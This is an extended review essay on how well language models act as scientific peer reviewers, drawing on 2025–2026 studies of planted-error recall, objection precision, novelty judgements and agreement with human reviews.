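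A model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels. It classed 39% as false alarms, 17% as trivial and 15% as unreasonable demands for detail. Another 22% appeared to be correct points that the author had dismissed. The planted-error test didn't measure precision, so the study's only evidence about it is these votes, which come from users who may be judging criticism of their own work.

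In the newest of these tests, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in copies of 15 machine-learning papers and 15 astrophysics papers, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors ranged from typos and small numerical mistakes to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper.

GPT-5.5 with a long, detailed prompt found 81.1% of the errors in machine learning papers and 61.3% of those in astrophysics papers. The researchers' own system, SKEPTHICAL, found 76.7% in machine learning and 70.6% in astrophysics. It combines models from three companies and requires them to run calculations and open the cited papers.

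Most of GPT-5.5's drop in astrophysics came from missed errors about what other papers had found. The model caught 58% of these errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models can recognise many false statements about the machine-learning literature without looking anything up. SKEPTHICAL, which had to open the cited papers, scored about the same in both fields. Alignment research overlaps heavily with machine learning, but much of the newest alignment work cites papers that are only months old and may be too recent to be in a model's training data.

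### Better models, better systems or easier errors?

The best results of the six tests that measured recall look like steady progress.

| Test | Errors | Best performer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | Admitted, ten fields | o3 | 21% |
| Zhang and Abernethy, mid-2025 | Admitted, mostly mathematics and physics | o3 | 48–51% |
| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | Planted, easy ones removed | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39% |
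| Tu and colleagues, January 2026 | Planted, over ten per paper | GPT-5, section by section | 62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | Planted, eight fields | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | Planted, machine learning only | GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81% |

Scores depend heavily on which errors are tested. The same model's score more than doubles from the first row to the second. GPT-5 scored 39% on errors that had been screened to remove easy ones and 62% on errors that had not, although a better procedure also contributed to the higher score. These differences are about as large as the whole rise between 2025 and 2026.

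The instructions and the surrounding system also affect how many errors a model finds. OpenAIReview added 12 points to GPT-5.5's recall and 25 points to a cheaper DeepSeek model's, though part of that gain probably comes from making more comments rather than understanding the paper better. In the machine-learning half of the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% of the errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 72% with a 978-line prompt. A model's failure to find errors after a one-line request may therefore reflect the request more than the model's ability.

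The choice of model still makes the largest difference within a single test. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors in machine-learning papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Nguyen and colleagues reached the same conclusion because GPT-5.5 with a single prompt outperformed most of the cheaper models, even when those models used OpenAIReview.

But these comparisons are between rival models of about the same date. None of the six studies tested both the best models of early 2025 and those of 2026 on the same errors. Newer models are very likely better at this, given the size of the gaps between models, but the table doesn't show how much better. Rerunning SPOT would help and would be cheap, since Zhang and Abernethy paid about six cents per paper to run o3. The result would need careful interpretation, because newer models may have seen the withdrawal notices in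 training.

Skill at finding one set of planted errors may not carry over to another. Tu and colleagues trained small models on errors they had planted, and the best model then found 57% of similar errors when shown one section at a time. Zubeldia and colleagues tested a detector from that project, built on the same small model, on full machine-learning papers with different planted errors, and it found 2.8% of them. Whole papers are harder to check than single sections, but a drop that large suggests that the detector had learned what the errors in its own test looked like.

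Low scores also go out of date faster than high ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, whereas later models usually keep the capabilities of earlier ones. OpenAI had already released a successor to GPT-5.5 when the November results came out. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would miss, but the scores of 70% and 80% are a better guide to what it would find, as long as the errors resemble the planted ones.

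### What agents missed in 72 student projects

Comparing language models with people who read the same work helps show which flaws the models miss. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. In each project, two or three students fitted a statistical model to data that change over time, such as disease cases or share prices. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked and combined their reviews.

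The researchers had four AI agents review the same projects in April and May 2026. All four ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could read and run the students' code. One had no special guidance, and the others had checklists or a procedure for challenging their own findings. Each could make at most 15 points, since the human reviews typically contained 10 to 12.

The agents found serious technical errors that the human reviewers had missed. One project was meant to compare a disease model with a version that included immigration. The code never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so the comparison almost certainly ran the same model twice. In another project, all four agents noticed that the students had used the number of people currently infected where they needed the number of new infections. The human reviewers had only suspected that something was wrong with the model. Lee and colleagues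 confirmed these errors by reading the code.

The agents found only 32% to 36% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. All four missed the same 271, which Lee and colleagues had Claude sort into five groups.

| What the agents missed | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 79 | The conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence |
| Interpretation of results | 77 | Treating a failure to identify a parameter as a failure of the search method |
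| Presentation | 60 | A time axis that runs backwards |
| How to improve the model | 40 | Several epidemic waves call for a different model structure |
| Context | 15 | Share prices not adjusted for stock splits |

More than half of the missed problems concerned the argument or the meaning of the results. An agent could check whether a calculation was correct, but tended not to check whether it supported the students' claims.

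Better instructions changed which problems the agents raised but did not close this gap. In one semester's 16 projects, an agent with a checklist flagged about 13 times that students had not compared their model with a simpler one, which the agent without guidance never did. But only the agent without guidance caught the immigration error, perhaps because the others focused on their checklists. The agents did not differ significantly in the share of human-raised problems they found.

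The agents may have found some of the missed problems but left them out because of the 15-point limit, for example by dropping a weak argument in favour of a bug. A model also matched the human comments to the AI comments, and when the researchers checked its matches, they found 75% clearly right and 7% wrong. In addition, Sonnet 4.6 was not the most capable model available.

A study without such a tight limit had very different results. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that, for 20 computer architecture submissions, reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 covered 139 of the 145 major concerns that human reviewers had raised. The reviews also included between 4 and 54 extra comments per paper. So the student projects are probably better evidence of which flaws an agent puts on a short list than of which flaws it can't find.

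### The flaws that matter in alignment papers

A common and serious flaw in alignment research is a test that doesn't measure what the paper says it measures. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training method makes a model more honest. They ask the model factual questions before and after training and find fewer false answers afterwards. The model may simply have learned more facts, even though the arithmetic is correct, the code works and the conclusion matches the table. To test honesty, the researchers would have to know what the model believed and check whether its answers matched.

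A model's success at finding planted errors is a poor guide to whether it would notice this flaw. When somebody alters a sound paper, the rest of the paper usually still fits the original version, so a reader can find the error by looking for a contradiction. The honesty paper contains no contradiction because it misinterprets its own measure from the start, and every section fits that misinterpretation. To object, a reader has to think of another explanation for the result without any hint from the text.

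The tests mostly leave out such flaws, often for good reasons. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and questions of interpretation because these rarely have an agreed right answer. Dycke and Gurevych broke only the links between results, conclusions and findings, because judging the method requires outside knowledge. Only 2 of SPOT's 91 errors concerned experimental set-up. The 85% recall for experimental errors in OpenAIReview's test is the most encouraging figure, because those errors included misinterpreted results, but the researchers had planted the misinterpretations in otherwise sound papers.

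Human reviewers seem to supply more of this broader criticism. When Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with official conference reviews, people had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. The comparison probably understates what the AI systems offered, because it included their comments on particular passages but not the general assessment at the start of each OpenAIReview report.

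*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compared human experts' main criticisms of two projects that AI agents had carried out with the agents' own final reviews. In one project, the expert objected to a sweeping conclusion from limited experiments, and the agent's review had made a similar point about its own null result. In the other, the expert couldn't see why the thing being studied mattered, while the agent's review complained that the paper lacked a clear positive claim. The agent came closer to the expert when the objection was about how much the evidence supported, but two projects are too few to establish a pattern.

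Current models are therefore most useful for checking whether an alignment paper is internally consistent and matches its code. These checks are valuable because human reviewers seldom run the code, and an experiment that evaluates the wrong version of a model, as the immigration project did, could mislead a company about a safety method. The best systems would probably also catch many claims that go beyond a paper's results.

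Nobody has shown that language models reliably notice when a paper's measure is invalid. A direct test would take alignment papers whose measures later turned out to be invalid and give them to models whose training data ended before anyone had pointed out the problem.

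## When a model objects to a paper, is the objection sound?

An expert needs time to check an objection that a model can write in seconds. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields. Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms and one rated each of the rest. The work took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per rating.

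At that rate, the time needed to find one good objection is seven minutes divided by the reviewer's precision. That is about 12 minutes at 60% precision and nearly two hours at 6%, which was o3's precision on the admitted errors in SPOT.

An expert can spend the time to find out whether an objection is sound, but a reader who can't check it has to trust it or ignore it. Suppose a company is considering a method for monitoring its AI agents, and a model objects that the researchers tested the method on examples from its training data. If nobody on the team can check this, they may drop a good method because of a flaw that doesn't exist. False objections can also damage a paper's reputation, and Zhang and Abernethy advise developers not to post model-written reviews online until somebody has checked them for false positives. False alarms were the largest group among the comments that OpenAIReview's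 users disliked.

### Objections that don't say what they dispute

An objection is easier to check if it names the claim it disputes. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) examined 60 human reviews of 41 papers rejected by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers highlighted 168 passages in which a reviewer disputed something the paper claimed. They then searched a list of the paper's claims for the ones each passage most directly disputed, and found none for 48 of the passages.

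They gave three tasks to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, which are all models from 2024 or early 2025.

- **Matching.** Given a reviewer's objection, the model had to find the claims it disputed. All four models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, although the experts themselves often picked different claims.
- **Labelling and rewriting.** The model had to say what kind of objection it was, such as insufficient evidence or lack of novelty, and make it more specific. The labels were about as good as another expert's, but the rewriting seldom helped. Depending on the model, human judges saw no difference in 45% to 78% of cases.
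- **Objecting from scratch.** Given only a claim and the paper, the model had to find a weakness. In more than 80% of cases, it raised a different issue from the human reviewer.

One rewritten objection concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The human reviewer had pointed to line 78 and asked whether the drop in scores was statistically significant. GPT-4o made the question more formal and left out the line number, which would have made the disputed sentence harder for the author to find.

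Ou and colleagues acknowledge that a different objection isn't necessarily wrong, and they used GPT-4o to decide which objections matched. But they also read the models' objections themselves and found them overly generic. Some objections were that the paper didn't discuss the claim at all. A complaint that a paper "lacks precise evidence" for a claim could apply to almost any paper, and an author can't refute it without guessing what evidence would be enough.

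The experts also disagreed about which human objections were sound. In a trial run, five of them labelled the same five reviews, and their agreement on whether the objections were sound was below 0.2 on a measure similar to kappa. If experts in the field disagree this much about each other's objections, we can hardly give a model's objections a precise accuracy score.

### What 45 scientists thought of the objections

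Kim and colleagues tested newer models and gave them more material and tools. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the originally submitted versions of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, covering the physical, biological and health sciences. The models worked as agents that could open the supplementary files, run the code and search the web. Each could raise up to five objections per paper and had to support them with quotations from the paper, its code or other sources.

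The scientists judged these objections alongside those of the journals' reviewers. They first decided whether an objection was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it had any, they decided whether the evidence was sufficient. They also chose each paper's best and worst human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Objections that were correct | Objections that were correct, significant and well evidenced |
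|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The models' objections were wrong or unclear about twice as often as the best human reviewer's, but their correct objections were more likely to matter. Of the three models' leads in the last column, only GPT-5.2's was statistically significant.

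The last column measures the quality of the average objection, not the whole review. Human reviewers had no limit on the number of objections and raised nearly nine each, including minor ones that lowered their average. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's 49% of the time.

About a quarter of the models' objections appeared in no human review. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the rest, so an objection isn't suspect just because no human reviewer raised it. But agreement among models is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the models raised the same points as each other far more often than human reviewers did.

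In 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, the scientists said that the model had treated normal practice in the field as a flaw. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist replied that CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place, keeps such information internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. In another 46 comments, the scientists said that the model's demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

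In 37 comments, the scientists said the model had reported something as missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality in China hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models. The paper described the correction over several lines and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues blame the amount of material. They say an agent that has read too many files to keep in memory has to work from a summary and can lose details.

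Anyone who finds the right passage can dismiss the air-quality objection, but dismissing the CERN one requires knowledge of particle physics. A similar objection to an alignment paper may be even harder to judge, because the field has so few settled conventions. For example, many alignment researchers experiment on small models because these are cheap. If a reviewing model objects to this, it may be unfamiliar with the practice, or it may have identified a limitation that a company needs to know about before relying on the result.

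Since experts' time is scarce, Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark in which a model judges the objections. This automatic judge seems to accept objections much more readily than the scientists did. It gave GPT-5.2 a precision of 89%, while the scientists gave it 60%, and the two sets of papers probably don't differ enough to explain that gap. GPT-5.4's precision of 94% on the benchmark should therefore be compared with the 89%, not the 60%. The benchmark's scores may still help to rank models, but they shouldn't be read as the share of objections that an expert would accept.

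### Objections with a calculation behind them

The scientists were impressed that the agents read code. In a paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 found that the main equation didn't match the algorithm. It also opened the code, which could run more than one version of the method, so a reader couldn't tell which version had produced the results. The scientist who assessed this objection said they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

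In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 redo calculations from 111 published papers that had used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for computing the properties of materials. The agents spent up to about four hours on each paper, and their results were within 5% of the published figure for 76% of the values they tested. Huang had asked them only to reproduce the results, but they also raised substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers, or 42%.

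One paper reported an energy gap of 571 units in tungsten disulfide, but the agent calculated 429. The agent's method had reproduced the paper's figure for a similar material to within 2%, which made a mistake in the agent's set-up less likely. Huang later added laboratory measurements, which put the gap at 400 to 410.

The 42% is the share of papers that drew a concern, and a concern may turn out to be wrong. Huang also reports that the agents made 85 of their 88 criticisms only after running a calculation, and concludes that criticism comes from reproducing a paper rather than reading it. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody had asked the agents to look for flaws while they read, and other models have found many errors by reading alone when told to look for them.

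Calculation also helps remove bad objections. In a longer study of one paper about very small transistors, an agent suspected that a more accurate method would change the results. It expected a larger band gap, which affects how a transistor switches, and therefore sharper switching. The calculated band gap was 69% larger, but the switching was slightly less sharp, and the agent recorded that its expectation had been wrong. A reviewer who had only read the paper might well have sent the author that objection.

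The same agent noticed that the paper assumed no electrical resistance where the transistor meets its wiring. It calculated that any realistic resistance would invalidate the paper's main claim for the smallest design. The journal's reviewers had raised 21 concerns over two rounds but not made this argument.

A model's calculation can be right even when it contradicts an expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with a definite answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

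Astra never saw the physicists' solutions in this test, so it wasn't criticising them. The mistakes came to light because somebody investigated why its numbers differed from theirs. This is still a useful way to check a paper if the paper contains something a model can calculate independently. But the model's objections can be wrong. Without web access, Astra wrongly dismissed two of the problems as impossible to solve.

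An audit of 340 statistical claims gave a more mixed result. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an agent and a person checking the claims agreed on 86% of them, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. Neither the person nor the agent could be relied on alone, but comparing their answers showed which claims to recheck.

### "This has been done before"

Objections about novelty are harder to settle. *PRISM (2026)*, a benchmark for AI reviewers, illustrates that it takes more evidence to dispute a paper's novelty than to support it. A search that finds no close match is some evidence that a paper is new, but a reviewer who says it isn't needs a specific earlier paper that did the same thing, and then someone has to read both papers to check.

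In another 2026 benchmark, NovGauge, researchers gave 18 models a paper and a possible earlier source and asked whether the paper's task, problem and method were new. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the verdicts were often right, though less often for methods than for tasks or problems. The models rarely made up evidence, but the passages they quoted often didn't support the reasons they gave.

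For example, suppose a model says that a method for detecting deception isn't new, and quotes an earlier paper that used a similar classifier to detect factual errors. The method may be old, but the quotation doesn't show that. An editor would have to compare the papers from scratch, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

Medical claims show the same weakness. In *Verifiable by Construction (2026)*, models had to back up clinical statements with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported 34% to 79% of the statements and partly supported most of the rest. A reader can confirm in seconds that a quotation is genuine, but still has to check whether it fully supports the claim.

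All 18 models in NovGauge were older than GPT-6 Astra. The newest evidence suggests that current models judge novelty well but describe it badly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, which came from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The models could search earlier work but not the papers that answered the questions.

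When Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly said that 98% of the questions were still open. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%. It usually acknowledged that a question was open but described related work as having mostly answered it. The other five models had the same problem to a lesser degree. In a wider comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones were more accurate when answering yes or no, but their ordinary answers differed more from their yes-or-no answers.

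The models often exaggerated what earlier papers had done. They described a cited paper as answering or nearly answering a question 43 times, and independent checks found 34 of these descriptions wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. A false novelty objection may therefore be fairly easy to catch by asking the model to compare the two papers in a separate task. Zyskind also built answers from the models' own verdicts and checks, which raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called a question open from 8% to 95%.

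It is less clear how much harm the vague answers do. Zyskind had other models play researchers deciding whether to pursue a project. After a vague answer, the models were much more likely to ask for an explanation of what was new, but they almost never recommended dropping the project. Human researchers may be more easily discouraged.

Models can also miss precedents for a paper's ideas. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test of literature search in which models older than Astra found fewer than a tenth of the hardest targets. If a model names no precedent, that is therefore weak evidence that the ideas are new.

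### Which objections are cheap to check?

The cheapest objections to check are those that point to something a reader can look up or recompute.

| Objection | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A number or equation is wrong | Redoing the calculation |
| The code doesn't do what the paper describes | Reading the line, or running it |
| Two passages contradict each other | Reading both in context |
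| The paper leaves something out | Searching the whole paper, its appendices and its code |
| Somebody has done this before | Comparing the paper with the earlier one in detail |
| The authors should have followed a different standard | Asking someone who knows the field |
| The result isn't important | No agreed test |

The first three usually take little expertise to check, although rerunning a long simulation can take a lot of compute. An objection that something is missing is harder to check than it looks, because confirming it takes a full search, even though a single passage can refute it. The author can often answer it fastest.

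Expert judgement is a less reliable check on an objection's significance than on its correctness. When two of Kim and colleagues' scientists rated the same objection, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its significance 60% of the time. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because significance had three levels and most objections were correct, which made chance agreement more likely on correctness. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was low for both, at about 0.3.

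Researchers may be able to check an objection that an alignment experiment doesn't measure what matters if the objection comes with a test. In the earlier honesty example, a reader told only that "this doesn't measure honesty" would have to judge the argument, but researchers could run a proposed test, such as repeating the comparison using only questions the model could already answer correctly.

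Readers can seldom check an objection to a conceptual paper directly. If a model objects that a proposed safety scheme depends on an unrealistic assumption about future AI systems, someone has to judge whether the model's argument is sound.

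## How closely do model reviews agree with human reviews?

Checking a model's objections one at a time uses up experts' time. A cheaper test is to compare the model's reviews with human reviews that already exist, which is easy for conferences that publish theirs. But a model can agree with a human reviewer in four different ways:

- **Similar scores.** Both give each paper about the same number.
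- **Similar rankings.** Both put the papers in the same order.
- **The same decisions.** Both accept and reject the same papers.
- **The same reasons.** Both praise and criticise the same things.

Suppose two reviewers score three invented papers out of 10, and a conference accepts anything that scores 6 or more.

| Paper | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| A probe for detecting lies | 7: it works on a new model | 9: the writing is clear |
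| A way to train honest models | 5: no comparison with simpler methods | 8: the topic is timely |
| A test for sandbagging | 3: it doesn't measure sandbagging | 7: it covers too few models |

The two reviewers rank the three papers in the same order, but their scores differ by 3 points on average, they disagree about accepting two of the papers, and their reasons don't overlap. Someone with time to read only five papers out of forty mainly needs a good ranking, while a company that wants to use the sandbagging test needs reviewer A's reason.

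### Scores and rankings

At least one model now comes closer to the average human score than individual human reviewers do. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested three models on 504 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers set one human reviewer aside and averaged the scores of the rest. On ICLR's scale of 0 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 1.2 points from that average, while the excluded reviewer was about 1.7 points away. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were further away than the human reviewer, at about 1.9 and 2.1 points.

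A small average gap between model and human scores can be misleading, because a reviewer can achieve it by always scoring near the middle of the scale. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) covers 984 papers from the shared reviewing system of the main language-processing conferences. Giving every paper 2.5 out of 5 produced an average error of 0.68 points, compared with 0.65 for the best of six models using the prompt that suited it best.

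Claude's scores agreed somewhat with ICLR's decisions. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude scored the accepted paper higher about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

Model scores can also be far too high and still be informative. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, gave the full text of papers to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models' average scores were between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, while human reviewers mostly gave between 3 and 7. Akella and colleagues say the scores were inflated by 3 to 5 points, but the average error in their own results was 2.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model.

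The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on the papers that human reviewers rated lowest, but by about 0.6 to 1.0 on those rated 7 or higher. Akella and colleagues take this to mean that the models do a decent job on strong papers, but a reviewer who gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern.

Score inflation seems fairly easy to reduce. The average error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 1.9 points to 1.1 on the same 339 papers when the model had stricter scoring instructions and more time to reason. Not all models inflate their scores, as the newer results below show.

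Scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated slightly better with citations after five years than human reviewers' scores did (0.21 versus 0.14). Both correlations are weak, accounting for about 4% and 2% of the variation in citations.

The comparison may also be unfair to the reviewers. A paper with five years of citations is older than gpt-oss-120b, which came out in 2025, so the model may have learned the paper's reputation in training, while the reviewers judged it when it was new. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality because they favour popular topics. The model's scores also correlated more negatively than the reviewers' with disruptiveness, a measure of how far later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors.

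Agreement depends on the model and on the wording of the request. In *PRAIB* (2026), Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues had five models rate 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but suits ordered ratings. GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, with alphas of 0.36 against 0.34 at ICLR and 0.26 against 0.24 at NeurIPS. The other four models agreed less.

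When Żurawicki and colleagues changed the prompt, GPT-5's new ratings agreed reasonably well with its old ones (0.76 at ICLR and 0.47 at NeurIPS). For the other models, the agreement was close to zero or negative. Their ratings depended more on the prompt than on the paper, so a single figure for such a model's agreement with people means very little.

### Accepted, rejected and outstanding papers

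Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, looked at decisions as well as scores. They took 300 submissions to ICLR 2026: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 selected for talks ("orals"), which only a small minority of papers receive. They matched the three groups by topic, removed any sign of the decision and gave each paper to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with identical instructions. The table shows the median rating for each group.

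| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none of their ratings distinguished orals from posters. The models also used less of the scale than human reviewers, whose ratings ran from 0 to 10. No model gave a 0 or a 10. Gemini's ratings were the most generous, and 16 of the rejected papers received an 8 from it.

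The comparison favours the human reviewers in two ways. First, the conference used their ratings to choose the orals, so they were bound to be higher for orals. Second, each model had to choose one of six ratings, while the human figure is an average of several people's ratings and can register smaller differences. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez accept that their result doesn't prove the models can't recognise excellent work. But a model that can separate accepted papers from rejected ones can't necessarily pick out the few best alignment papers of the year, so anyone hoping to use a model for that should test it directly.

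### Do models and people complain about the same things?

In 2023, Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's feedback with human reviews and provided early evidence that the two agree. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in their study the two overlapped significantly and researchers found GPT-4's feedback helpful.

More recent estimates of the overlap differ widely. Hatzel and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's reviews contained about half of the weaknesses that human reviewers had mentioned, while Żurawicki and colleagues put the figure at 93% for the older GPT-5. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse than GPT-5, so the gap probably comes mainly from differences in the studies' methods.

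GPT-5 listed about ten weaknesses per paper, while a human review listed between five and six, and a longer list has more chances to match. Each team also relied on a single model to decide which points matched. Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their model's matches against human judgement.

Overlap figures also don't show differences in emphasis. When Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses in their sample into 14 themes, several of the main themes appeared in both human and model reviews. But the model reviews more often included the criticism that a paper hadn't compared its method with enough existing methods, while the human reviews more often mentioned missing information on computing costs, perhaps because human reviewers are more likely to imagine having to run the method.

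### Matching rankings, different responses to edits

Two reviewers can rank papers similarly but respond to different features of them. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, tested this on two acceptance predictors, models that read a paper and estimate its chance of acceptance. Both started from the same small language model but were trained on different collections of papers.

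The two predictors' rankings of 198 ICLR papers correlated at 0.60. Yang and Wang then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rewrite single paragraphs to make them more convincing without changing the facts or the strength of the claims. A second model rejected rewrites that changed the meaning, which left 3,321. When the two predictors ranked the rewrites of each paper, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.05.

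The rewrites typically changed the scores by only 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a single space to a paper changed them about half as much. So the predictors may have disagreed mainly about trivial changes. They did agree somewhat (0.23) about which paragraphs did the most damage when scrambled. However, Yang and Wang also cite an earlier study of revisions to whole papers, which tested two models that write reviews. The models' scores for the original papers correlated at 0.80, but the gains they assigned to revisions correlated at only 0.09 to 0.42.

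Yang and Wang's test also included a much simpler classifier, which used word frequencies and counts of things like figures, equations and citations. It can't follow an argument, yet its rankings of whole papers correlated at 0.73 with one predictor and 0.55 with the other. Given an accepted and a rejected paper, it scored the accepted one higher 70% of the time, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 71% on a different set of ICLR papers.

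The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from about 21,000 past decisions. Claude may have reached its 71% by understanding the papers, but agreement with the decisions isn't enough to show this, because a program that understands nothing can match them about as often.

None of these experiments compared a model's response to edits with a person's. Still, if a team revises an alignment paper until a model's score rises, a human reviewer may not see any improvement, even if the model usually ranks papers as people do.

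### AI reviews at a large conference

The largest trial so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Generating the AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations, so the trial doesn't measure agreement on either. A survey with 5,834 responses asked people to assess both kinds of review.

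Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions.

Among reviewers and the senior members who oversee them, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

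In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. This is supported by a separate test in which Biswas and colleagues planted flaws in published papers. Their system found 76% of the flaws affecting correctness but only 45% of those affecting significance.

The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from a model, so enthusiasts or opponents may have influenced the averages. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li adds that authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as they usually must with human reviews. This may have made the AI reviews seem better, because a long list of minor complaints is much less annoying when authors can ignore it.

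### How human are the human reviews?

Another problem with comparisons to recent human reviews is that models wrote some of those reviews. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the detection company Pangram analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. Both *Style over Substance?* and the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez drew their human baselines from that conference, so part of the agreement they measured may be agreement between models.

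Banning models doesn't stop reviewers from using them. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban or a policy that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's detector classed only 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the looser policy. Detectors often mistake human reviews polished by a model for AI text, so the true shares of human-written reviews are probably higher. But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model.

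Average scores and acceptance rates were almost identical under the two policies. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that help from models affects a review's wording more than its verdict. But the evidence is weak, since many reviewers ignored the ban and the looser policy didn't allow models to judge the papers.

### Should a model agree with human reviewers?

The best argument for judging models against human reviews is that there is often nothing better, and reviewers usually know the subject. If a model's ranking had no relation to theirs, its developers would need a good explanation. Agreement with reviewers is stronger evidence when several of them have reached the same view independently, and a model that praised a paper they all considered poor would deserve suspicion. Hatzel and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about rejected papers (a correlation of 0.41)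 than about accepted ones (0.21), although the figure for rejected papers is based on only 26 papers.

Model reviews are hard to compare with human reviews because human reviewers agree only weakly with each other. Hatzel and colleagues cite a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In Hatzel and colleagues' own data, the scores of two people reviewing the same paper correlated at 0.26.

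Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus an independent error of similar size across reviewers. If two reviewers' scores correlate at r, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with either reviewer's at only √r, which is about 0.51 when r = 0.26. A language model whose scores correlate with a reviewer's at 0.3 could therefore be a better judge than the typical reviewer, even though 0.3 looks like poor agreement.

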